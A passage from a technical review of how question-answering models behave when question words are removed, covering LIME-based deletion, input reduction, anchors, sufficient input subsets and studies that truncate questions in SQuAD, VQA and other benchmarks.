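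Replacing a word in a question can also change the correct answer. Filling the gap in "What type of ___ is found at the Grand Canyon?" with "bird" produces a fluent question with a different answer, so the model's output should change, and the change is not a sign of fragility. Fluent replacements don't solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs either. One of the five methods that Hase and colleagues compared averaged the model's predictions over likely replacement words, and its accuracy was often more than ten points below that of the best method.

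Random seeds affect explanations even among equally accurate models. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) compares explanations across models that differ only in the randomness of their training and all score 100% on the test data. In all but one comparison, shuffling a text's words significantly changed how closely the models' explanations agreed. Basaj and colleagues report results for a single trained DrQA model. A model from a second training run might answer the same full questions equally well and still have different root questions.

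### Sampling, kernel width and sample size

At the default kernel width, LIME gives much more weight to nearly complete questions than to very short ones. For a question of ten different words, the copies that keep only one or two words carry about 2% of the total weight combined. Nearly a third of the root questions consist of one word, yet DrQA's behaviour on one-word questions had almost no influence on which word remained.

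A wider kernel would change that, but Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width, ν. In one of their examples, the word "came" has a negative coefficient when ν is about 0.1 and a positive one when it is above 0.2, so a deletion experiment would remove the word early under one setting and late under the other. The phrase "default settings" does not reliably identify the width either, since Mihaila and colleagues give the default as 0.75. At that width, a one-word copy of a ten-word question would have a weight of 0.66 instead of 0.02. Basaj and colleagues do not state the width they used.

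If the kernel is so narrow that only the copies with one word missing count, all three words look equally important, because the invented model is right on all three copies. A tie-breaking rule or a rounding error then sets the order of deletion, which determines whether the reported root question has one word or two. If "type" comes last in that order, the root question is "type" alone. If it comes first, the root question is "rock Canyon", and if it comes second, the root question is "type" and one of the other words.

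The number of copies matters less for questions than for longer texts. Mardaoui and Garreau's guarantee is of no practical use here, because the number of copies it requires grows with the ninth power of the number of words and with e^(10/ν²), which is about 10^69 at the default width. But this is only an upper limit on the number needed, and in their simulations the default of 5,000 copies gave results close to the theory for texts of about 30 distinct words. For the ten-word version of the invented example, a rough calculation puts the random error of a coefficient at about 0.01 with 5,000 copies and just under 0.1 with 60. Even 60 copies would usually be enough to detect the gap of 0.34 between "type" and "rock", but they would be too few to detect a gap of 0.05.

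Some work on large language models, where each run costs money, does use samples that small. In *RoPE-LIME*, Picov and Goru (2026) used 60 altered copies per question to score the words of 50 questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They compared the top-scoring words with five words per question that they had marked by hand as influential. The average F1 was 0.51, against 0.37 for an earlier LIME-style method, and ranged from 0 to 1 on individual questions. F1 here measures agreement with the hand-marked words, not how much the scores would vary on a second run.

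Two features of Picov and Goru's method would cause problems in a deletion experiment. To save money, they take the answers from GPT-4o mini but compute the scores with a smaller model, Qwen-8B, so the scores describe how Qwen-8B responds to an answer that another model wrote. Picov and Goru also score each word by the absolute value of its coefficient. A word that strongly lowers the probability of the answer therefore gets a high score, and a procedure that deletes the lowest-scoring words first would keep it until near the end.

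Researchers usually check stability by repeating the whole procedure. *Which LIME should I trust?*, a 2025 survey by Knab, Marton and colleagues, lists instability among LIME's five main problems and traces it to causes including small changes in the input, the sampling and the underlying model. These causes can be hard to separate. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) notes that an earlier experiment on text may have underestimated LIME's stability, and links this to the instability of LIME's own sampling.

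*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures LIME's stability on document images with a common metric, the average rank correlation between pairs of runs. This metric suits deletion experiments in that they use only the ranks, but it can be high even when the result of the deletion has changed. If two runs rank the words of a ten-word question identically except that the top two are swapped, the rank correlation is 0.988, but the runs end with different one-word questions. Repeating the entire deletion and comparing the root questions would be a better check for these experiments.

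### One answer word in place of the whole answer

Basaj and colleagues computed scores only for the first word of the reference answer. This works when the same question words determine where an answer starts and where it ends, which is not always the case. Suppose a passage says that Ada Lindqvist designed a bridge, and the question is "What was the designer's first name?" The right answer is "Ada". Without "first", a model may well return "Ada Lindqvist". Both answers begin with the same word, so "first" gets a score near zero and is removed early, even though it determines where the answer ends. The study's lenient scoring rule would not catch the change.

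More recent work on language models scores the whole answer. Kang et al. and Wang et al. both measure how probable the model's complete original output remains after part of the input is removed. Because the target is the model's own output, the scores don't depend on a reference answer. With free-form answers, however, the score can fall when only the wording changes. If the original output was "1931" and the model replies to a shortened question with "It was built in 1931", the probability of the original wording may be very low although the answer is the same. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the removed words were important.

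### A constant context

Keeping the passage constant is reasonable for comparing question words with each other, but each score then applies only to that question and passage together. The score of "type" would probably differ if the Grand Canyon passage also described types of fish. Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) argue in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* that reading comprehension depends on how question words and passage words correspond. They found that methods which score pairs of words predicted a model's behaviour on edited inputs better than methods which score single words.

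The scores also don't show what the passage contributes by itself. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.6 when the question is empty and 1.0 when it is complete. The question words can account for only the remaining 0.4. A chart of their scores shows each word's share of that amount but doesn't show how small the amount is.

Running the model once on an empty question fills this gap directly. The constant term of LIME's linear model estimates the same output, but poorly. LIME does sample empty questions, but at the default width their weight is 0.0003, so the constant is almost entirely an extrapolation from longer questions. For the three-word example, the constant is −0.33, while the true output on the empty question is 0.

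### Root questions as upper bounds

LIME's order gives one subset of each size, so the length of a root question is only an upper bound on the shortest length that would be enough. A ten-word question has 120 subsets of three words, and if the one on LIME's list fails, the other 119 remain untested. A tenth of root questions have seven or more words, but this is weak evidence that DrQA needed that many. Basaj and colleagues also computed the scores once, for the full question, although a word's importance can change when other words are removed.

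Hase and colleagues found direct evidence that LIME's ranking is not an especially good way to find sufficient subsets. They gave each search method the same number of model runs, typically 1,000, and picking the best of many random subsets beat LIME's top-ranked words in 9 of 10 comparisons. On SNLI the gap was 21.5 points of confidence. Random search tests many subsets on the model and keeps the best, while LIME uses its runs to fit scores and then relies on one ranking. That difference would also apply to question words, though they never searched over those.

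For short questions, a researcher can do without either. Hase and colleagues tested every subset of the tokens in inputs of up to about ten tokens. For a ten-word question, this takes about 1,000 runs, a fifth of the 5,000 that LIME makes by default. Testing every subset would find the shortest sufficient one with certainty, and in the invented example it would find "rock Canyon" as well as "type". The number of subsets doubles with each extra word and passes a million at twenty words, so longer questions still require a method for choosing which subsets to test.

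## Searching for the shortest question that keeps the answer

For longer questions, most researchers search one step at a time. Feng and colleagues, for example, repeatedly delete the least important word, a method called input reduction. They tried it on DrQA with SQuAD questions, on an image model with VQA questions, and on a model trained on SNLI sentence pairs.

### The removal loop

Measuring leave-one-out importance takes a separate run of the model for every word. Feng and colleagues estimate it from a gradient instead. Let **e**ᵢ be the embedding of word i, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network. Then

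$$I(w_i) \approx \mathbf{e}_i \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{e}_i} P(y \mid q, c)$$

The gradient measures how fast the model's confidence changes as each number in a word's embedding changes. Its dot product with the embedding estimates how much confidence the model would lose if the embedding were set to zero. For example, if the embedding is (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.1, 0.05), the estimated drop is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. One forward and one backward pass through the network are enough to compute this estimate for every word.

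The estimate assumes that confidence changes linearly. It also treats a deleted word as a blank, whereas real deletion moves the later words forward. Feng and colleagues report that the estimate still selected the same words for removal as an exhaustive check.

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the full question and record its answer.
2. Score every remaining word with the gradient.
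3. Delete the word with the lowest score and run the model again.
4. If the answer is the same, return to step 2. If it has changed, restore the word and stop.

For SQuAD, an answer counts as the same only if the model selects exactly the same span. The search does not use the reference answer, so wrong answers stay wrong and the model's accuracy is the same on the reduced questions as on the originals.

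One unlucky deletion can end this loop early, so Feng and colleagues use beam search, which follows several shortened versions at once. From a version with L tokens, they try deleting each of the max(1, min(5, L − 3)) least important tokens separately. This gives five candidates at ten tokens, two at five tokens and one at four or fewer. If deleting the least important of four tokens changes the answer, the search drops that version, even though deleting one of the other three might have kept the answer.

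Delta debugging, a search method from software testing, avoids this problem. It deletes large blocks first, then smaller ones, and stops only when it can't remove any single remaining piece without changing the answer. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) applied it to the worked examples in a prompt for large language models, and removed 65.3% of the characters on average without changing the logical formulas that six models produced. The paper did not shorten the questions themselves.

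Even delta debugging can miss a shorter version that requires deleting two pieces together. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, proved that finding the smallest sufficient subset is NP-complete for a common type of neural network, so no known method is fast on every input and always finds the shortest version.

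### The Broncos and Tesla questions

One SQuAD passage mentions that the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility before the Super Bowl, while the Broncos practised at Stanford University. DrQA correctly answers "Stanford University" at every step of this reduction:

| Question | Start confidence | End confidence | Word deleted next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 | Broncos |
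| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 | the |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 | Where |
| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 | |

After the first deletion, a person can no longer answer the question, because the passage gives a practice site for each team, but DrQA's confidence hardly changes. The last deletion, of "Where", reduces the product of the two confidences from 0.84 to 0.20, although Feng and colleagues describe confidence as staying high throughout. The exact-span rule still accepts the result because "Stanford University" remains the top answer.

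In the Tesla example, the passage says that John Jacob Astor IV invested $100,000 in a new lighting system and that Tesla spent the money on his Colorado Springs experiments. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrinks to "did". DrQA still returns "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rises from 0.78 to 0.91.

Like "type" in the Grand Canyon question, "did" doesn't occur in the passage, so the model can't be matching it to a word there. "Did" may have contributed very little to the answer, but input reduction, as Feng and colleagues describe it, doesn't include running the model on an empty question, which would settle this.

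### What remained, and what people made of it

The reduced questions averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD and 2.30 on VQA. These counts probably include question marks, since the procedure treats them as separate tokens. The models were slightly less confident with the reduced questions than with the full ones on SQuAD, and slightly more confident on VQA.

Feng and colleagues then gave crowdworkers 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. One group saw the original questions and another saw the reduced ones. Human F1 on SQuAD fell from 80.58 with the original questions to 31.72 with the reduced ones, and human accuracy on VQA fell from 76.11% to 40.60%.

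A second test compared each reduced question with a version of the same length made by deleting words at random. Workers saw the original question and chose which of the two short versions they preferred. They chose the reduced version 53.70% of the time on SQuAD, which is close to chance for 200 examples, and 61.60% of the time on VQA, which is harder to attribute to chance. Feng and colleagues still describe the choices as almost fifty-fifty.

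This second test measures how the fragments look to people. Feng and colleagues do not report how often DrQA kept its answer when given the randomly cut questions, and the LIME study also lacks this comparison.

Other models leave fragments that look less strange. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020), Wang, Tuyls and colleagues ran input reduction on a BERT model trained on SQuAD. Stop words (common words such as "the" and "did") made up 24.2% of the remaining tokens, and only 0.1% of the reduced questions consisted entirely of stop words. That last count may omit fragments that kept a question mark, so the true share of fragments like "did" could be higher. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) also describes mostly meaningful fragments from a BERT sentiment model, but its procedure never deleted the phrase naming the thing under review, which helped keep the fragments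 readable.

Wang and colleagues also showed that gradients can mislead the search. They merged a sentiment classifier with a small network that barely changed its predictions but gave stop words very large gradients. The share of stop words in reduced film-review sentences rose from 21.7% to 61.5%. With the same method, the share in reduced SQuAD questions rose much less, from 24.2% to 28.1%. Like an unreliable LIME ranking, the false gradients only changed which sufficient fragments the search found.

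### Why the model stays confident

Feng and colleagues mainly blame overconfidence. They compare reduced questions to "rubbish examples", a term from image research for inputs that a model classifies with high confidence even though a person would not assign them to any class. DrQA's training raises the probability of the right answer to complete questions, but includes nothing that lowers the model's confidence when a question stops making sense.

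On this account, the low importance score of "Broncos" is accurate because DrQA was about as confident without the word, and the fault is in the model. Feng and colleagues also checked whether training for too long had made DrQA overconfident. They repeated the reduction on copies saved after each pass through the training data. The early copies gave similar results, so stopping sooner would not have solved the problem.

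Fragments that look like nonsense may still carry statistical information. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) found that image classifiers made confident predictions with 95% of an image masked. It describes the remaining pixels as valid statistical patterns in the benchmark that are enough on their own for high test accuracy. A question fragment could likewise be associated with certain kinds of answer in SQuAD.

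Feng and colleagues found some evidence for this on SNLI. They gave 150 sentences that had been reduced using one model to a model with a different architecture, which made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. With three possible labels, unrelated errors would agree much less often, so the two models had probably learned some of the same patterns from the data. Feng and colleagues do not report such a test for SQuAD questions. Even if "did" makes one kind of answer more likely, it hardly justifies a confidence of 0.91.

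Leave-one-out importance on a full question often highlights words that people find reasonable, yet repeated deletion leaves words that they find absurd. Overconfidence does not explain this mismatch, which Feng and colleagues attribute to importance scores that shift after each deletion.

For example, the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" eventually shrinks to "What". After "contest" is deleted, "advertisement" is the most important word. But once "QuickBooks" is deleted next, "advertisement" becomes the least important word, so it is deleted too.

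Invented numbers show how this can happen:

| Words present | Confidence in the original answer |
|---|---|
| Both "QuickBooks" and "advertisement" | 0.80 |
| Only "advertisement" | 0.80 |
| Only "QuickBooks" | 0.40 |
| Neither | 0.80 |

At first, deleting "advertisement" lowers the answer's score by 0.40, while deleting "QuickBooks" doesn't lower it. Once "QuickBooks" is deleted, deleting "advertisement" no longer lowers the score. In this example, "QuickBooks" pushes the model towards a wrong answer unless "advertisement" is also there to counter it.

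Feng and colleagues call this second-order sensitivity, meaning that deleting a word barely changes the prediction but greatly changes the importance of other words. In the example, the size of the effect is 0.80 − 0.80 − 0.40 + 0.80 = 0.40. The effect would be zero if each word added a fixed amount to the model's confidence.

### Training the model to be unsure about fragments

If overconfidence is the cause, training a model to be less certain about fragments should help. Feng and colleagues measured uncertainty with entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which is highest when all answers are equally likely. With four possible answers, the entropy is 0.40 if one has a probability of 0.91 and the others 0.03 each, and 1.39 if each has a probability of 0.25.

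They ran input reduction on every training question and then continued training, with the aim of maximising

$$\sum_{(q,c,y)} \log P(y \mid q,c) + \lambda \sum_{(\tilde q,c)} H\bigl(P(\cdot \mid \tilde q,c)\bigr)$$

Here y is the right answer to the full question q, and q̃ is a reduced question. The first term preserves the model's performance on full questions, and the second trains it to be uncertain about reduced ones. The weight λ was 0.001 for SQuAD and 0.0001 for VQA.

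| Measure | SQuAD before | SQuAD after | VQA before | VQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy on full questions | 77.41 | 78.03 | 61.61 | 61.54 |
| Mean length of reduced questions | 2.27 | 4.97 | 2.30 | 2.87 |
| Human score on reduced questions | 31.72 | 51.61 | 40.60 | 51.85 |
| Preference for reduced over random (%) | 53.70 | 62.75 | 61.60 | 61.88 |

The Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. "Where was the Manned Spacecraft Center located?" had previously shrunk to "Where" and now shrank only to "Where was Manned Center located". Some results were still odd, such as "What risk because of the 2008".

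People do better with longer fragments, so the rise in human F1 from 31.72 to 51.61 doesn't prove that the search now kept better words. The preference test is more informative because Feng and colleagues cut the random versions to the same lengths as the new reduced questions. The preference for the reduced questions rose by about nine points on SQuAD but hardly changed on VQA.

As a control, they trained models on questions cut at random to the same lengths. This improved neither accuracy on full questions nor the length of the reduced ones. The benefit therefore depended on using the fragments that input reduction found. One possible reason is that the models were already unsure about many random fragments, which would leave little to correct.

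Hase and colleagues trained their models to answer from a fragment of the question, while Feng and colleagues trained theirs to be uncertain when given one. Which approach is better depends on whether a fragment should count as a short question or not count as a question.

### Anchors

The Broncos reduction leaves open whether DrQA would also answer "Stanford University" to a question about the Panthers. Settling that requires changing the other words instead of deleting them. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, do this systematically. An anchor is a set of words A from the question that meets the condition

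$$\Pr_{z \sim D(\cdot \mid A)}\bigl[f(z,c) = f(q,c)\bigr] \ge 0.95$$

Each z is an altered question that keeps the words in A. Its other words are replaced with random words of the same part of speech, and words closer in meaning to the originals are more likely to be chosen. The model must give its original answer to at least 95% of these questions.

The search starts with no fixed words and adds one at a time, tracking up to ten candidate sets. It estimates each set's success rate from samples, and takes more samples where the best candidates are hard to tell apart. Among the sets that pass, it picks the one with the greatest coverage, which is the share of altered questions in which the set's words appear.

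In one example, an image model answers "dog" to "What animal is featured in this picture?", and the anchor is the single word "What". The model also answers "dog" to "What floor is featured in this picture?" and "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?". *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), an earlier workshop paper, gives the example of "How many bananas are in the picture?", where the word "many" is enough to keep the answer at "2" about 95% of the time. The altered questions ask about people, zebras and planes.

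Calling a set of words an anchor is a stronger claim than calling it a reduced question, because the claim covers many complete questions instead of one fragment. DrQA's answer to "Where did practice Super?" shows only that this fragment produces "Stanford University". For the four words to be an anchor, DrQA would also have to keep giving that answer for nearly all replacements of "Broncos" and the other missing words. If it correctly gave the San Jose State facility when asked about the Panthers, that would be evidence against the anchor but would not affect the reduced question. The altered questions are also closer in form to the training data than the fragment is, although nobody can say what the right answer to the toenail question would be.

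However, an anchor is not always enough to preserve the prediction when the other words are blanked out. Bassan and colleagues tested this with a BERT model that classified film reviews. They found that 89.1% of anchors preserved the prediction when random words replaced the rest of the review, but only 39.6% did when a blank token replaced each of the remaining words. These anchors contained about 1% of the input on average, so the masked reviews were almost entirely blank.

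Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict an image model's answers to new questions about two pictures. The students could also say they didn't know.

| Explanation seen | Correct predictions (%) | Questions attempted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 and 68.4 | 39.8 and 30.8 |
| One LIME explanation | 57.5 and 76.3 | 71.5 and 54.2 |
| One anchor | 93.0 and 98.9 | 31.9 and 27.3 |

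Each cell gives one figure for each of the two pictures, and the percentage correct counts only the questions participants attempted. The LIME explanation made participants more willing to guess, but on the first picture they were slightly less accurate than with no explanation. An anchor applies only when its words are in the question, so it is easier to know when to abstain.

### Sufficient input subsets

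The sufficient input subsets of Carter and colleagues are closer to reduced questions, but they are found by a different search. The search masks the input's features one at a time, always choosing the one whose masking lowers confidence least. It continues until everything is masked, even if confidence falls below the required threshold. Then it restores features, starting with the last one masked, until confidence reaches the threshold again.

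Suppose the confidence threshold is 0.7 and the model's confidence is 0.8 with six words, 0.6 with five and 0.75 with two. A search that stopped at the first failure would return the six-word subset, but this search continues and finds the two-word one. A full pass over a ten-word question would take 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 runs of the model.

*Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (2021) works in the opposite direction, adding the most helpful word at each step. This takes less compute when a few words are enough, because the model only processes short inputs. But the search may overlook a pair of words that raises the model's confidence only when both are present. This is why Carter and colleagues prefer to remove words instead.

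After finding one subset, the method masks it and searches the remaining features for another. It repeats this until the features left can no longer produce the decision. In one beer review, it found three separate sets of words, each sufficient for a strongly positive prediction about the beer's aroma.

Carter and colleagues' method also returns nothing if a completely masked input already passes the threshold. They did not test question answering, but a similar check would be easy to add to input reduction to detect answers that come from the passage alone.

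They compared their subsets of the beer reviews with the same number of words chosen by LIME or integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one. The words those methods chose often left the model's confidence well below the threshold, and both methods needed significantly more words to reach it.

Subsets found with one model were typically insufficient for another model trained on the same reviews. This result is not directly comparable with the 81.3% agreement on SNLI, because the second model's prediction had to exceed 0.85 for the reviews, whereas on SNLI the second model only had to choose the same one of three labels.

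### How input reduction differs from the LIME study

Although Basaj and colleagues also used DrQA, perhaps in a different trained copy, their search differed from input reduction in several respects:

| | LIME study | Input reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Importance scores | Computed once, on the full question | Recomputed after each deletion |
| Answer used for scoring | First word of the reference answer | The model's own answer |
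| Versions followed | One | Several at a time |
| Test after deletion | At least one word shared with the reference | Exactly the same span as before |
| When deletion stops | When one word is left | When the answer changes |

Some of these differences favour shorter questions in the LIME study. Its looser test would accept "experiments" as an answer to the Tesla question, while input reduction would stop there because the span had changed. The LIME study could also continue past a version that failed and find a shorter one that worked.

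Other differences favour input reduction. If "advertisement" ranks high at the start, a fixed order keeps it until near the end, even if it stops mattering once "QuickBooks" has been deleted. Input reduction ranks the remaining words again after each deletion, so it would then delete "advertisement". It also follows several versions of the question at once, which makes it more likely to find a short one.

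Both studies found very short questions that kept the model's answer, but the two searches may not leave the same words. A researcher could test this by running both searches on the same questions with the same trained DrQA and counting how often they leave the same words. If the words usually differed, neither set could be called the words that determine the answer.

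## Cutting questions by a fixed rule

Input reduction and the LIME study use the model's own outputs to choose which words to delete. Other researchers shorten every question in a dataset by the same rule, such as keeping only the first half or the first word, and then score the model on the whole set. In reading comprehension, models often lose most of their accuracy on these shortened questions, which seems to contradict the results from input reduction and the LIME study.

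### Half of a question about an image

In their 2016 study of VQA models, Agrawal and colleagues gave three models longer and longer openings of each question, from no words to the full text. One model had no attention mechanism, so it could not weight some regions of the image more than others. The other two models had attention, and one of them had won the 2016 VQA Challenge. At each length, the researchers measured each model's accuracy and how often its answer matched the one it gave to the full question.

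| Model | Accuracy on full questions (%) | Same answer from half the question (%) | Share of full accuracy kept with half the question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without attention | 54 | 40 | 68 |
| With attention | 57 | 49 | 74 |
| Challenge winner | 60 | 45 | 67 |

Most VQA questions have four to ten words, so half a question is usually two to five words.

The last column makes half a question look more informative than it is, because the model without attention already scores 24% from the image alone. With the first half of the question, it reaches 68% of its full accuracy, or about 37%. The first half therefore adds about 13 points, and the second half adds another 17.

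The opening words of a VQA question also predict the answer well. When Agrawal and colleagues introduced the dataset, they tested a rule that ignores the image and gives the most common answer for the question's type, such as "How many" or "What color". It scored 37.54% on a different part of the dataset, about the same as the model without attention scored on half questions.

Models have especially little accuracy to lose on yes/no questions, which make up 38% of the dataset. Always answering "yes" scores 70.81% on them, partly because an answer gets credit even if only a few of the ten people gave it, while the best model in the dataset paper scored 80.50%. This makes it less surprising that the attention model in the 2016 study was as accurate after the first few words of a yes/no question as after the whole question.

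A model can change its answer when a question is shortened and still be right. One question in the 2016 study is "Where is the light fixture in the photo?", and the reference answer is "bathroom". The model without attention answers "window" to the full question but "bathroom" when it receives only "Where". The one-word question therefore counts as a success if the test measures accuracy, but as a failure if it measures whether the answer stays the same. When this model received half of each question, it kept its answer 40% of the time and its accuracy was about 37%. Some of that accuracy probably came from answers that had changed, because otherwise the unchanged answers would have to be right about 92% of the time.

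Agrawal and colleagues also dropped one part of speech at a time from the full questions. Dropping question words changed most of the answers, more than dropping any other part of speech, and dropping pronouns changed the fewest. The ranking depends on the kind of question, though. For yes/no questions, dropping adjectives had the largest effect, probably because many of these questions ask about an attribute ("Is the cup empty?"). For questions not answered with yes, no or a number, dropping nouns did.

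Dropping a class of words tests whether the model needs those words, not whether they are enough on their own. For the question "What type of surface is the man standing on?", the model without attention correctly answers "grass". Given only "What", it answers "umbrellas", and given "What type of", it answers "kite". It answers "grass" only once the word "surface" is included.

### The first words of a reading question

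Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, cut each question in 12 datasets to its first four, two or one tokens. They gave the shortened questions to models trained on full questions, using BiDAF where the answer is a stretch of the passage and the Gated-Attention Reader for multiple-choice questions. The table shows results for six of the datasets, with F1 for the first four and accuracy for the two multiple-choice ones, RACE (English exams) and MCTest (stories).

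| Dataset | Mean question length | Full question | First 4 | First 2 | First 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 11.8 | 77.2 | 44.6 | 25.0 | 14.9 |
| NewsQA | 8.0 | 56.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 23.8 |
| TriviaQA | 19.0 | 49.3 | 25.0 | 18.5 | 12.5 |
| QAngaroo | 3.6 | 49.3 | 49.1 | 48.0 | 47.5 |
| RACE | 11.5 | 42.7 | 38.4 | 37.7 | 36.4 |
| MCTest | 9.4 | 34.3 | 36.1 | 33.9 | 34.9 |

On SQuAD, BiDAF keeps 58% of its F1 with four question tokens, 32% with two and 19% with one. For some questions, one token is enough to get the same answer. For example, BiDAF answers "November 2014" to both "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?" and "When". The passage contains only one date, so a model that recognises the type of answer can find it without the rest of the question.

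Basaj and colleagues suggest that a short passage often contains only one candidate answer of the right kind. Sugawara and colleagues inspected 60 SQuAD questions by hand, 30 from an easier subset and 30 from a harder one, and found only one candidate for 23.3% of the easier questions and 10.0% of the harder ones. Weighted by subset size, that is about 21% of SQuAD, which supports the suggestion for only a minority of questions. BiDAF reached an F1 of at least 0.5 from two tokens on a similar share of questions, 22.4%, but the hand-inspected sample is too small to conclude much from the match.

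QAngaroo scores hardly fall because its "questions" are database entries with a blank, such as "country_of_citizenship Henry VI of England". The first token names the whole relation, so it is far more informative than "What" or "When". The average query also has only 3.6 tokens, so a limit of four tokens often removes nothing.

The relation also narrows the likely answers. *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents* (2017), which introduced the dataset, tested a rule that picks the candidate most often correct for that relation in the training data. The rule scored 38.8%, close to BiDAF's 42.9%, while a random choice scored 11.5%. When the researchers replaced the candidate names with placeholders, the rule's score fell to 12.0% but BiDAF's rose to 54.5%. BiDAF could therefore learn to use the surrounding text when it could no longer rely on common answers.

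Another possible reason the multiple-choice scores stayed flat is that they started near chance. Guessing among four options gives 25%, and the Gated-Attention Reader scored only 34.3% on MCTest, so its score had little room to fall. In later tests by the same group, a stronger model, BERT-large, dropped from 87.8% on full MCTest questions to 64.1% when only the question words remained. The earlier result is better evidence that the Gated-Attention Reader made little use of MCTest questions than that a question's first word is enough to answer it.

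### Question words alone, or no question

*Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2019) reports those later tests. The researchers kept the interrogatives ("how" and words like "who" and "what"), wherever they occurred, instead of the first word. They also ran the model on empty questions, and the difference in results shows how much the interrogatives contribute.

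| Dataset | Full question | Interrogatives only | No question |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 91.5 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| HotpotQA | 63.6 | 15.0 | 10.0 |
| DuoRC (film plots) | 58.4 | 14.2 | 10.8 |
| CoQA (conversations) | 77.4 | 20.1 | 6.7 |
| MCTest | 87.8 | 64.1 | 61.6 |
| ARC (science exams) | 52.7 | 35.6 | 36.6 |

On SQuAD 1.1, adding the interrogatives to the passage raises BERT's score by only 3.2 points. On MCTest, the model's 64.1% is only 2.5 points above the 61.6% it scores with no question.

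BERT-large's score of 15.2 on SQuAD 1.1 is also close to the 14.9 that BiDAF scores with only the first token, although BERT scores 14 points higher on full questions. The two cuts differ, but most of BERT's advantage evidently depends on words that both remove.

These scores come from a model trained on full questions, so they don't measure how much information the fragments contain. A model trained on interrogatives alone might do better. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained models on passages without questions, and these models often did surprisingly well. Their accuracy exceeded 50% on 14 of the 20 bAbI tasks, which use simple artificial stories. SQuAD appeared better constructed.

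### Why no question can score higher than one word

Sen and Saffari applied three cuts to five datasets, all of which include some unanswerable questions. They used BERT-base models trained on full questions. The last column gives the F1 of a simple rule, discussed below, that uses only the question's first word and a list of the names and dates in the passage.

| Dataset | Full question | First half | First word | No question | Entity rule |
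|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 36.4 | 22.8 | 49.5 | 30.0 |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 61.4 | 50.3 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 43.6 | 26.3 | 13.4 | 11.3 |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 45.8 | 31.8 | 30.4 | 25.2 |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 20.2 | 17.2 |

On SQuAD 2.0, BERT scores higher with no question than with the first half of one because of how unanswerable questions are scored. Of the 11,873 development questions, 5,945 have no answer in the passage, and abstaining on one of these earns full marks. A program that always abstains therefore scores 50.1, which is close to BERT's 49.5 on empty questions.

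BERT selects a span more often when it is given a word such as "Who". It then loses the mark on every unanswerable question it attempts, and gains little on the answerable ones because its guesses are usually wrong. A model can therefore get more answers right and still score lower. As an example with invented rates, if half the questions are unanswerable, BERT abstains on 30% of both kinds, and its guesses on the answerable ones earn an average F1 of 0.2, then its score is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.22. That is 22 points, close to the observed 22.8.

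Sugawara and colleagues report a score of 50.1 on SQuAD 2.0 both when only the interrogatives are kept and when the question is empty. They explain that the model abstained on every empty question. With only the interrogatives, it scored 8.6 on answerable questions and 47.3 on unanswerable ones, an average of about 28, so the 50.1 probably comes from choosing the abstention threshold that gives the highest score. Neither 50.1 nor 49.5 is evidence that a model can work out answers without a question.

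Abstention also affects comparisons between studies. On TriviaQA, BiDAF lost 75% of its F1 when only the first word of each question remained, while BERT lost 46%. These percentages are not comparable, because Sen and Saffari tested BERT on a version of TriviaQA that rewards abstaining on unanswerable questions, and the version used with BiDAF did not. This weakens their suggestion that BERT may have overfitted more.

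Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, gives clearer evidence that one word can help. Keeping only the first word of the question raises the score by 17.6 points over giving no question, compared with 2.2 points on QuAC. Passages in Natural Questions average 96 words, the shortest of the five datasets, so they probably contain fewer candidate answers of each type.

### Guessing from the type of answer

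To test how well answer types alone could identify answers, Sen and Saffari wrote a rule that uses no trained reading model. If the question starts with "who", the rule returns the first person that a name-recognition program finds in the passage. For "when" it returns the first date, for "where" the first location, and for "what" the first organisation, event or work of art. The rule's F1 is between 40% and 52% of BERT's full-question F1 on every dataset except NewsQA, where it is 19%.

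The rule shows that a reader can score well on many questions without understanding them, but not that BERT follows the same rule. Given the same first word, BERT scores 14 points higher than the rule on Natural Questions, so it must also be using something else, perhaps the position of a name or the words around it.

An even simpler rule ignores the question and always returns the first person named in the passage. It scores 26.7 on SQuAD 2.0, only 3.3 points less than the rule that uses the first word. The first person named is unlikely to be the answer to a quarter of all questions, so some of the credit probably comes from passages that name nobody. For those passages the rule returns nothing, which would count as correct if the question is unanswerable. Sen and Saffari do not separate the two sources of credit, so the score may be a poor measure of how often the answer is the first person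 named.

### Why searches and fixed rules seem to disagree

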